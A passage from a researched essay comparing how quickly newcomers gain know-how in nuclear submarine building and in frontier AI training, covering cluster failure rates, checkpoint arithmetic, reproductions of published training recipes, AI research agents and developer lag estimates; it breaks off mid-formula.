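The plan that the three governments published in 2023 starts with hands-on training. Australian sailors train at American and British nuclear schools and serve on the two navies' submarines, while Australian shipyard workers learn maintenance at Pearl Harbor. From 2027, American and British submarines are due to rotate through a base in Western Australia. The United States intends to sell Australia at least three *Virginia*-class boats from the early 2030s. Australia plans to complete its first home-built nuclear submarine in the early 2040s, using a British-led design and a sealed reactor that never needs refueling.

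In 2026 the program is still training people and preparing shipyards and bases. If it keeps to its schedule, the first Australian-built boat will arrive about twenty years after the announcement, even though the leaders are helping and will supply the reactor. Part of that time is for designing the submarine and building a shipyard, which would take anyone years.

The countries teaching these skills are also short of capacity. American yards have recently built little more than one attack submarine a year, about half the rate needed to supply both navies. US law also requires the president to certify that a sale will not weaken the American fleet. Britain plans to build its own boats of the new class at Barrow, the yard that needed Electric Boat's help with *Astute*.

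## Engineering records of large AI training runs

Something breaks every few hours in a large AI cluster, so its operators get far more practice than the Barrow yard had before it tested *Astute*. Several companies have published counts of these breakdowns and described how they deal with them. The records help show whether keeping a training run going takes years to learn, or whether a newcomer can learn the skill quickly or buy it.

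### Why one fault stops the whole run

Pretraining proceeds in steps, which take about 20 seconds each on Meta's largest cluster. In a typical step:

1. Each group of chips takes a different batch of text. Every group holds a complete copy of the model, which it divides among its chips because no single chip has enough memory.
2. The group calculates gradients, numbers that indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error.
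3. The groups exchange their gradients and add them together, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.
4. The next step starts once every chip has finished.

If one chip fails, the others wait for results that never arrive. Standard communication software fixes the list of participating chips at the start and cannot simply remove one later. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that all the chips, including those still working, then have to reconnect and return to the last checkpoint.

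Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. (Some later papers give 2.7 or 2.8 hours because they include 47 planned stops.) Multiplying 3.1 hours by the number of chips shows that an average chip, together with its share of the surrounding equipment, stopped the job only once in about 5.8 years. The parts were very reliable, but interruptions were frequent because the run needed all of them working at once.

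### What goes wrong

During 54 days of the Llama 3 training run, confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the unexpected stops, with faults in the chips alone causing 59 percent. Software restarted the job automatically nearly every time, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

The most common causes of failure change as engineers fix them. On a later Meta job with about 32,000 chips, faults in the chips' calculating circuits fell from first place to fourth, at 7 percent. Faults in the chips' memory were the most common, at 23 percent, and a bug in the built-in software of solid-state drives was causing new failures.

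A slow machine is harder to find than a failed one because it may report no error. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), from a Korean software company, cites two studies of production clusters. In one, slow machines affected 59 percent of jobs with 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed them by about a third on average. In the other, slowdowns wasted 10 percent of all chip time, mostly because of unevenly divided work rather than faulty hardware. Midday heat also affected chip speed during the Llama 3 run, slowing the whole job by 1 to 2 percent at some times of day.

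Meta's engineers find the machine causing a problem by looking at which chips are waiting. Every 5 to 20 seconds, a program records which exchange each chip has reached. If the job has stopped, the program follows the chain of waiting chips to the one at the end. If the job is slow, it looks for the chip that spends the least time in exchanges, because that chip arrives last and doesn't wait. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, the program identified the right machine 97.8 percent of the time, although these test jobs used only hundreds of chips.

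Network links can also fail or slow down. If each chip's link to the network failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a link failure about every 26 minutes. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, are more concerned with links that keep working at reduced speed, and cite a finding that slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average. When they simulated an exchange among 16 chips and slowed one chip's link, the whole exchange slowed to the speed of that link.

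Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, often because of a manufacturing defect or wear. One flipped bit can turn 3.141 into 3,248 or change a number too little to matter. Because the chips add their gradients together, one chip's bad result spreads to every copy of the model. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-PRISM* that Meta attributed six of its Llama 3 interruptions to such errors, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. They also simulated defects in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare errors, but in some circuits and number formats even a moderate error rate could ruin the training. The runs averaged about an hour and a half of computing, so they cannot show how small errors add up over months.

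Meta's 32,000-chip job had 37 interruptions from numerical problems, and engineers traced all of them to seven machines. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which machine held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They also wrote a test that repeats a short training run on a machine and checks that the results match exactly.

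The training loss, which measures the model's error, normally falls slowly but sometimes jumps. Llama 3's engineers saw few jumps and never had to intervene. *SIGMA* (Microsoft Research, 2025) describes instabilities that built up unnoticed, in one example for 25,000 steps. They did not occur in smaller models, so experiments on those models could not have revealed them. The worst instability came from unsuitable starting values for some parameters. It took 14 days to diagnose and wasted 15 days of training.

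Programming errors can go unnoticed too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classified incidents from 778,135 training jobs at the Chinese company over three months. In 11 percent of incidents, the job hung, slowed down or produced invalid numbers with no clear sign of the cause. A hung job may write nothing to its logs for 30 to 60 minutes.

An error message does not always identify the cause of a failure. In one month, ByteDance's large jobs had 62 errors in which a program tried to use memory it was not allowed to use. The engineers traced 41 to their own code and 21 to the hardware or underlying software. Deliberate restarts to change the code or data made up 17 percent of all incidents. If a job fails just after such a change, it is hard to tell whether the new code or a machine caused the failure.

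### Interruption rates and lost time

The published counts are easier to compare when converted to interruptions per 1,000 chips per day. The figures for BLOOM and OPT-175B, two openly documented models from 2022, come from the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The conversion for Meta's 2026 paper assumes eight chips per server.

| Run or cluster | Chips | Published count | Per 1,000 chips per day |
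|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 chip failures a week | 0.4–0.7 |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 992 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | About 2.9 or more |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 0.47 |
| Job in Meta's 2026 paper | About 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 0.29 |
| Solar Open (South Korea) | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | 0.61 |
| Microsoft cluster with new chips | Over 1,600 | 5.52 disruptions a day | Up to 3.5 |

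The sources count different things, so only large differences between their rates are meaningful. Meta's rate fell roughly tenfold between OPT-175B and the 2026 paper, though better hardware may explain part of the improvement. The Korean cluster's rate was not much higher than Llama 3's, which suggests that a newcomer gets considerable reliability just by buying established chips.

Meta's Llama 3 run had more than 90 percent effective training time, and the 32,000-chip job had 95 to 97 percent. ByteDance reached 97 percent on a three-month job with 9,600 chips. When its engineers cannot quickly identify the faulty machine, they remove a whole group of suspect machines and continue with standby machines that have already passed their checks. They can save a checkpoint at every step using less than 0.9 percent of the time. They also hold back some code changes until a fault stops the job anyway.

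ByteDance published its result before Meta's 2026 paper, so these records show no sign of a long American lead in keeping training runs going. But companies choose which runs to describe, and they have little reason to publish records of runs they abandoned. Two well-documented successes also can't show how many other companies could do the same.

A run with high effective training time can still produce a poor model if the data or settings are bad. It may also use the chips inefficiently. Microsoft's engineers trained a 200-billion-parameter model for 75 days with only one instability, but used 21 percent of the chips' theoretical computing speed.

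### How often to save a checkpoint

An operator who seldom saves a checkpoint has to repeat a lot of work after each failure, while one who saves constantly spends too much time saving. Suppose that each save halts training for a time C, that the job saves after every T of training, and that failures occur at random with an average time M between them. Saving takes up about C/T of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work on average, and the repeated work takes up T/(2M) of the time. The total is:

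share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0

best interval T = √(2CM)

smallest loss = √(2C/M)

At this interval, the job loses as much time to saving as to repeating work. The formula is approximate and is most accurate when both C and T are much shorter than M.

A cluster of 100,000 chips as reliable as Llama 3's would fail about six times as often, or once every 30 minutes. With a save time of 30 seconds, the results are:

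| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best time between saves | 13.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 7% | 18% |
| Further loss if each restart takes 10 minutes | 5% | 33% |

Engineers can reduce the loss from saving and repeated work by saving faster. If each save halted training for only 3 seconds, that loss would fall from 18 percent to below 6 percent. Restarts are a bigger problem for a growing cluster because the loss from them rises in direct proportion to the number of chips, even if each restart takes no longer than before. The loss from saving and repeated work rises only with the square root of that number.

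### Beyond 32,000 chips

Restarts take longer on larger clusters. At Meta, the time just to reconnect the chips rose from 17 seconds with 16,000 chips to about 200 seconds with 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues put a full recovery at up to 10 minutes and expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 percent, before subtracting time spent repeating work.

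At the per-chip failure rate of the 32,000-chip job, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every 50 minutes, rather than every 18 minutes as estimated. The two figures may count different events, but if they are comparable, the larger cluster was also less reliable per chip. Operators therefore cannot assume that a good reliability record at one size will hold at a larger one.

Meta's engineers divided the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with thousands of chips and a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group has to restart, and the others continue training. The restarted group copies the model's current state from a healthy group, contributes zeros to one exchange of gradients and is then synchronized with the others.

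In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. The amount of data used in each step now varies, which could affect the finished model. The engineers found no significant harm, but tested for it on only 256 chips.

Standard communication software could not add and remove groups during a run, so Meta wrote its own. Before the cluster was ready, the engineers tested the new system on ordinary processors that imitated 100,000 chips. In these tests, the routine that checks which groups are healthy took 9 seconds. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and it took the same time on the real cluster. The builders of the N1 had no comparable way to test their whole first stage before it flew.

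Researchers outside the large companies are also working on faster recovery. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, note that many failures leave the hardware usable. Restarting on the same machines resolved 23 percent of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and could resolve 73 percent in a study of 256 chips. *Leto* keeps a standby copy of the training program ready on each machine and preserves the model's state in memory. In an earlier projection, a run on 131,072 chips would fail about every 14 minutes, so even an 88-second recovery would waste 10.6 percent of the time. In simulations of a cluster that size, *Leto* kept the run productive more than 95 percent of the time, but its largest real test used 72 chips.

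### When the chips are new

Some of what an experienced team has learned no longer applies when it moves to a new kind of chip. Microsoft's engineers found this in 2025, when they began training on a cluster of what they call early-life accelerators. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, before they had calculated anything. Half of the large jobs failed within 2.67 hours, and recovery took 2.5 hours on average. Many faults had no defined error code, so the alarms the engineers used on established chips often missed them.

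The new chips' software also made arithmetic errors. It calculated some gradients incorrectly in attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, and gave inconsistent results when multiplying matrices. The engineers took four days to diagnose one of these errors. When the loss behaved strangely, they first had to work out whether the cause was their training method or the chips' software.

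The engineers began to test every machine before giving it work, automated the diagnosis of faults they had already seen, and arranged for faster repairs. Average recovery time fell to less than 10 minutes. The share of the cluster's capacity in effective use rose nearly eightfold to 94 percent, which implies a starting level of about 12 percent. (This figure covers the whole cluster, so it is not comparable with ByteDance's 97 percent for one job.) By July, about three months after the system went into use, a job on 2,048 chips had run for 79 hours without interruption.

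Three months is far less time than the Soviet Union needed to quiet its submarines. Microsoft already had its own cluster-management software and years of experience with other chips, so a newcomer would probably have taken longer. But the engineers also had more than five disruptions a day to learn from, whereas the N1's designers learned of about one fault a year. Frequent, fairly cheap failures should let engineers acquire this kind of skill much faster.

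Chinese developers are attempting a similar move, partly because US export controls limit their access to Nvidia's chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chips have worked well for running finished models, but that developers have struggled to train on them. In June, a team that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all the parameters, which is much harder than running the model. However, pretraining a frontier model takes far more chips and time.

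DeepSeek reportedly plans to go further with its next model, V5, by training it on Huawei Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026), specifically the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). If DeepSeek publishes its interruption rates, as Meta did, they would be good evidence of how much of its experience a skilled team can apply to unfamiliar hardware.

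Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is another Chinese developer working with domestic chips. In June it adapted its GLM-5.2 model to run on chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to 东方财富网 (*智谱上线并开源GLM-5.2，适配华为昇腾、摩尔线程、沐曦等国产算力平台*, 2026). TechNode reported in July that the company had finished a 1GW-class data center using only Chinese chips (*Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips*, 2026). In September it raised about $5 billion, partly to pay for large-scale training and further work adapting its software to these chips (杨, *智谱宣布完成约 50 亿美元融资，用于下一代 GLM 基础模型研发*, 2026). The data center and the funding show that Zhipu is serious, but not that it can sustain a long training run on Chinese chips.

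### How much of the skill can a newcomer buy?

The Korean run in the table is a useful case because no single company had to supply all the expertise. Upstage developed the model, Solar Open, which has 102 billion parameters. The other partners were the telecommunications company SKT, Nvidia's Korean branch, the storage company VAST Data, and Lablup. The cluster had 60 machines for training and 3 spares.

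When the job grew to 60 machines, storage became a bottleneck that had not appeared in tests with two to four. The partner companies found the cause by pooling their monitoring data, and Lablup believes none of them could have found it alone. As with aircraft engines, someone still had to integrate the purchased parts, but here a group of companies did it rather than the model's developer.

Their recovery methods were also much less developed than Meta's. Only 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts succeeded, although that was better than the 12.5 percent success rate for manual restarts. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without. Operators sometimes excluded a machine from a job because it had become slow, and three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions. The operators had no measurements of each step's speed, so they noticed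 slow machines only by comparing sessions.

A team training on 504 chips can tolerate slow recovery from failures. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or about one every 78 hours, so if each took 1.9 hours to recover from, the team would lose about 2 percent of its time. On Llama 3's cluster, which had a failure every 3.1 hours, the same recovery time would take up about 60 percent. On 100,000 chips, the next failure would usually happen before the job had recovered from the last one. A newcomer could therefore train a respectable model with skills that would be inadequate at the frontier.

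Other small teams have managed runs of this size with simple methods. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare machines ready and swapped one in after each failure. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a brand-new cluster, where someone had to resubmit the job by hand after each error. The team used Nvidia's training software and had removed most software bugs in preliminary tests. Its 7-billion-parameter model took 49 days of effective training time, and a 40-billion-parameter model was still in training when the report appeared.

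A newcomer attempting a larger run can get a lot of help for free. Microsoft has released the software it wrote for its difficult new cluster, and Meta has described its method for 100,000 chips in detail. Following Meta's method would still take considerable skill, because it depends on Meta's own communication software and on a network that spans several buildings. Some of the people who know how it works are already elsewhere. Meta's paper has 23 authors, two of whom list Thinking Machines and Genesis Molecular AI as their employers.

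Chip suppliers can help only as far as their own experience goes. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Nvidia has many customers who train large models, but Huawei has no frontier developer of its own to prove its chips. Huawei provides the hardware and basic software, and DeepSeek's engineers make them work for its models. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, possibly by 2027.

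Others can then use some of DeepSeek's work. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its software tools for Ascend chips. In December it released the system it uses to run its models on those chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) presents this second release as a way to spare other companies a long period of adaptation. However, machine failures are less disruptive when running a model than when training one, because a failed machine normally interrupts only the requests it is handling.

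AI systems may soon supply some of the skill as well. 证券时报's *智谱GLM：AI在十万卡国产集群上自建推理系统 两周推理吞吐大幅提升* reports Zhipu's claim that AI built the system for running its models on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips and greatly increased the cluster's output within two weeks. If AI can do the same for training, a newcomer could buy expertise that companies now have to hire or develop.

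## What published training recipes leave out

To train a good model, a company has to keep a cluster running and choose the data, the settings and the training method. Many developers publish these choices. If competent outsiders follow a published recipe and still get a worse model, the original team probably knew things it left out, perhaps without noticing.

### Reproducing DeepSeek's result

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering, and published a report on the reinforcement learning used to train it. The report included a smaller experiment that applied DeepSeek's method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The trained model scored 47 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students.

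*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from ByteDance and two universities tried to match that score. They started with the same Qwen model and used a plain version of the published method, but their model scored only 30 percent, or about 9 of the contest's 30 problems rather than 14.

The method, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case.
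2. A program gives each answer +1 if the final number is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right answer then counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

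The team found several faults in the plain version. One was that it cut off and penalized any answer that exceeded a maximum length, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. The team first ignored these answers, and later added a penalty that rose gradually as an answer approached the limit.

The model also began giving nearly identical answers to the same question, so it stopped finding better approaches. Part of the reason was a limit on how much one update could raise a token's probability. Under the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent could rise only to 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent could rise to 100 percent. The team raised the limit to 28 percent.

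The plain method gave every answer equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counted only a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, training did little to discourage long answers full of repetition and gibberish. The team gave every token equal weight instead.

The last fault concerned questions that were too easy or too hard. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing. More questions became useless in this way as the model improved, so the team discarded them and drew new ones until each batch was full.

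| Change, in the order the team made it | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38% |
| Penalize long answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Discard questions that were all right or all wrong | 50% |
| DeepSeek's result | 47% |

*DAPO* appeared on March 17, 2025, eight weeks after R1, and its final version needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. Each change takes only a sentence or two to explain, and the team published its code and data. The insight explanation predicts this kind of quick recovery.

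ByteDance was already experienced, though, and several other groups had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 report had omitted critical details, but they closed the gap with their own solutions, which may differ from DeepSeek's. Their experiment was also much smaller than R1 and covered only mathematics.

Yu and colleagues call reinforcement learning a complex systems engineering challenge. The effects of small changes in the data or settings can grow during training, and a change that should help often does something else. Scores on the training questions were also a poor guide to scores on new ones. The team therefore tracked several measurements during each run, including the length and variety of the answers. As in the earlier calculation about testing, an imitator that can see what went wrong needs far fewer trials.

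### Faults that only a full run reveals

Some developers publish their mistakes as well as their methods. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did so in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The playbook warns that published research shows only what worked and makes every decision look obvious in hindsight.

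After a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was performing worse than the team expected. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) traces the problem to the seed, the number from which a computer generates random values. The software divided each layer of the model among several chips, and every chip used the same seed to fill its share of the parameters with random starting values, so the shares began as copies of each other. The team fixed this by adding each chip's number to the seed, but had to start the whole run again. A test with a model that fits on one chip could not have revealed the bug.

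The same run also kept slowing down because the program that supplied the training data built an index that grew with every step. A test has to be long as well as large to reveal this kind of fault.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes its data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with its models. Its early OLMo models had sudden jumps in training loss. The researchers linked some of these jumps to documents that repeat the same short sequence many times, and began filtering out such documents. A brief test may contain too few of them to cause a jump. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists stable infrastructure and a more stable architecture among the many things the institute needed to build a competitive model.

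*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model scored within a few points of strong open-weight competitors in mathematics and coding. The model also outperformed Stanford's Marin 32B and Apertus 70B, two other models with fully published recipes. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that SmolLM3 beat models of similar size from Meta and Alibaba.

Small organizations can therefore train good models in the open, although these models were well below the frontier. Ai2 and Hugging Face had both trained several earlier generations of models, so their results don't show that an organization without that experience could do the same from the published recipe.

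### Predicting a large run from small ones

To predict how a full-size run will turn out, developers train small models of increasing size, plot the final loss against the computation used, and extend the curve. A common form is:

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became. A sets the size of the avoidable part of the loss, and b sets how fast that part shrinks as computation grows. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

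The prediction is less reliable when a developer compares two recipes. In an invented example, both recipes have an E of 1.7. Recipe 1 has an A of 1 and a b of 0.10, and recipe 2 has an A of 0.95 and a b of 0.09.

| Computation | Loss with recipe 1 | Loss with recipe 2 | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.650 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.494 | 2.472 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.331 | 2.328 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2.098 | 2.115 | 1 |

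A team that picked the winner of the three small tests would choose the wrong recipe for the large run. A more experienced team would notice that recipe 2's advantage was shrinking and might run another test. But if the loss varies by 0.01 between identical runs, the third comparison is too close to interpret.

Testing training data on small models can also mislead. Hugging Face notes that training on scientific papers from arXiv can make models worse, especially small ones, because the papers are specialized and narrow in style. A developer that tested the papers only on a small model might therefore reject data that would harm a large model less, or even help it.

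Choices also interact. The playbook's rule is to adopt a change only after a test shows that it helps, and then to use the improved version as the starting point for the next test. This is sensible because there are too many combinations to test them all, but in Rivkin's model the same procedure can get stuck on a local peak. Choosing which combinations to test takes judgment, which a list of final settings doesn't record.

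Finally, a good forecast of the loss holds only if the large run works. A follower can copy the prediction method from published papers, but it has to do a large run to find faults like Microsoft's instabilities or the seed bug in SmolLM3.

### What people who train models say

Nathan Lambert, who worked on training models at Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that an organization can do a lot of good research on individual parts and still be unable to put a model together. Improvements from many groups have to go into one model, and a few people make the final decisions about architecture and data. In his view, things go wrong when managers insist on including their own team's work, information stays within one group, or leaders impose a technical choice that experiments do not support.

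This description is close to the integration explanation, but the evidence behind it is hard to check. Lambert relied partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of AI companies. He also inferred from the pace of releases that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had a good culture, and that Meta was still looking for one. Explaining a company's success by its good organization is circular if the evidence for that organization is the success itself.

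His figures for Tülu 3, a post-training project at Ai2, are more concrete. The team worked from mid-July to November 21, 2024, and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from experimental training runs.

| Model size | Share of experiments | Chips per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | About 80% or more | 8 or 32 | Less than a day |
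| 70 billion | About 19% | 32 or 64 | 2–3 days |
| 405 billion | A handful of runs | 256 | Several days |

Results on small models carried over very well to larger ones. Switching to a different base model caused more difficulty than moving to a larger one. The project had more than 20 authors, but Lambert thought that two to four focused engineers could apply its published methods. He estimated that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Computing power was the greatest bottleneck, which supports the explanation based on money and hardware. But the team skipped pretraining by starting from Meta's Llama models, so its experience covers only part of the work.

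In 2024, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was then leading its post-training, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that post-training was something of a moat because it was complex and needed many skilled people and a lot of tacit and organizational knowledge. He also thought smaller companies could largely catch up by copying the outputs of someone else's model.

In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, members of its GPT-4.5 team described how much easier a training run becomes once somebody has done it. They said GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people. When Sam Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch, Alex Paino estimated 5 to 10. Daniel Selsam added that just knowing someone else has succeeded helps a great deal. The team members also recalled that, during the GPT-4.5 run, engineers had traced several seemingly unrelated faults to one rare bug in a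 standard function for adding numbers.

Hugging Face says that two or three people could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. In 2021 and 2022, dozens of contributors worked for a year on the software and data for BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3.

These estimates refer to different kinds of teams. Paino meant people already at OpenAI, who would have its software, data and colleagues, as well as recent practice on a larger model, GPT-4.5. His estimate therefore shows how much an organization can learn, but little about what an outsider would need. Hugging Face meant anyone with enough chips, but such a team would depend on public software that others had debugged over many years. The core of one widely used training program, Megatron-LM, has 93,000 lines of code.

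All of these speakers have something to gain. OpenAI benefits if investors believe that its experience is hard to copy, which may have influenced Schulman, although his remark about copying outputs works against that interest. Lambert's institute depends on the belief that published recipes are useful. Hugging Face does more business if more people think they can train models, so it has a reason to stress how easy training has become. Yet it calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team training a model every quarter will improve much faster than one training a model every year.

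An AI team can train a small model every two or three months, while a submarine yard may wait several years for its next boat. Hugging Face expects a well-equipped team that keeps up this pace to reach the top within a short time, though it doesn't say how short. Few teams can afford to practice at the largest scale.

### AI agents that run experiments

AI agents may change how much a follower has to learn, but in 2025 they were still poor at reproducing research. In OpenAI's PaperBench test, agents tried to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21 percent. On a set of three papers, people with doctoral-level training scored 41 percent after 48 hours of work.

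By September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later figures from the company, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), show rapid improvement in the share of tasks that agents finish without help:

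| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so the models themselves may have improved less than the figures suggest.

AI agents are already useful for monitoring training. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Zhipu says that AI built its inference system in two weeks, so the two companies' tasks or standards of success must differ a good deal. At Anthropic, the AI model Claude has diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

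Agents are weaker where success is hard to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured public models for the evaluation organization METR. On new tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

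*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths forecasters extrapolate from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmarks tend to leave out the unclear goals and messy code of real research.

Some of the work that published training recipes leave out is easier to automate than the rest. An AI agent can monitor logs continuously, notice a slowdown and try several fixes, because it can measure whether the run has recovered. Predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale is harder to automate, since the answer may come only after months of expensive computation. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue and what to scale up.

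That division may not last. OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

### Who benefits first

A follower can already buy a lot of this help. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public list prices, according to The Rundown AI. At that rate, a team of 20 would spend $48,000 a day, or about $12 million over 250 working days, which a company with the money for a frontier cluster can afford. The agents can also explain error messages and unfamiliar software at any hour, which newcomers would otherwise need an experienced colleague for.

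However, the leader can use its best models before it sells them. Suppose that a follower is six months behind and that new agents double the pace of research for any company that has them. If both companies get the agents on the same day, the follower can cover the six months of progress in three. If the leader keeps them to itself for a while, the lag once both have them is:

new lag in months = (old lag + leader's head start) ÷ 2

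With a six-month head start, the lag is still six months, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so the leader's advantage in capability has doubled. With a one-year head start, the lag grows to nine months. The follower gets closer in calendar time only if the head start is shorter than the original lag. This calculation assumes that both companies use the agents equally well and have enough chips to test the results.

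Some evidence suggests that the leaders are already gaining speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR had no comparison group, though, and other changes at Anthropic may have contributed.

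Anthropic also treated details of its work as useful to rivals. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This suggests that at least some of Anthropic's advantage consists of facts that others could use, since a few pages of description would be of little use to a competitor if everything important lay in the habits of a large organization. However, a company may also withhold such details out of caution.

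Agents do not remove the need for computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computation for experiments, but that a shortage could still come. A follower with fewer chips would probably run short sooner. It could rent the same agents as the leader and receive the same suggestions, but it could test only a few of them at scale, and agents are still weak at judging which to choose.

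## Measured gaps between AI developers

Most published comparisons of AI developers estimate a parity lag, the time between the leader's first model at a given level and a follower's. The estimates reflect everything that goes into a finished model, including chips, data and know-how, so they can show how long leads last but not why. They are also a poor measure of the routine-operation lag, because a company can release a good model even if it wasted half the time in its training run.

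### From test scores to months

No single test works for long, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research organization, therefore combines many tests, called benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each test is:

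expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

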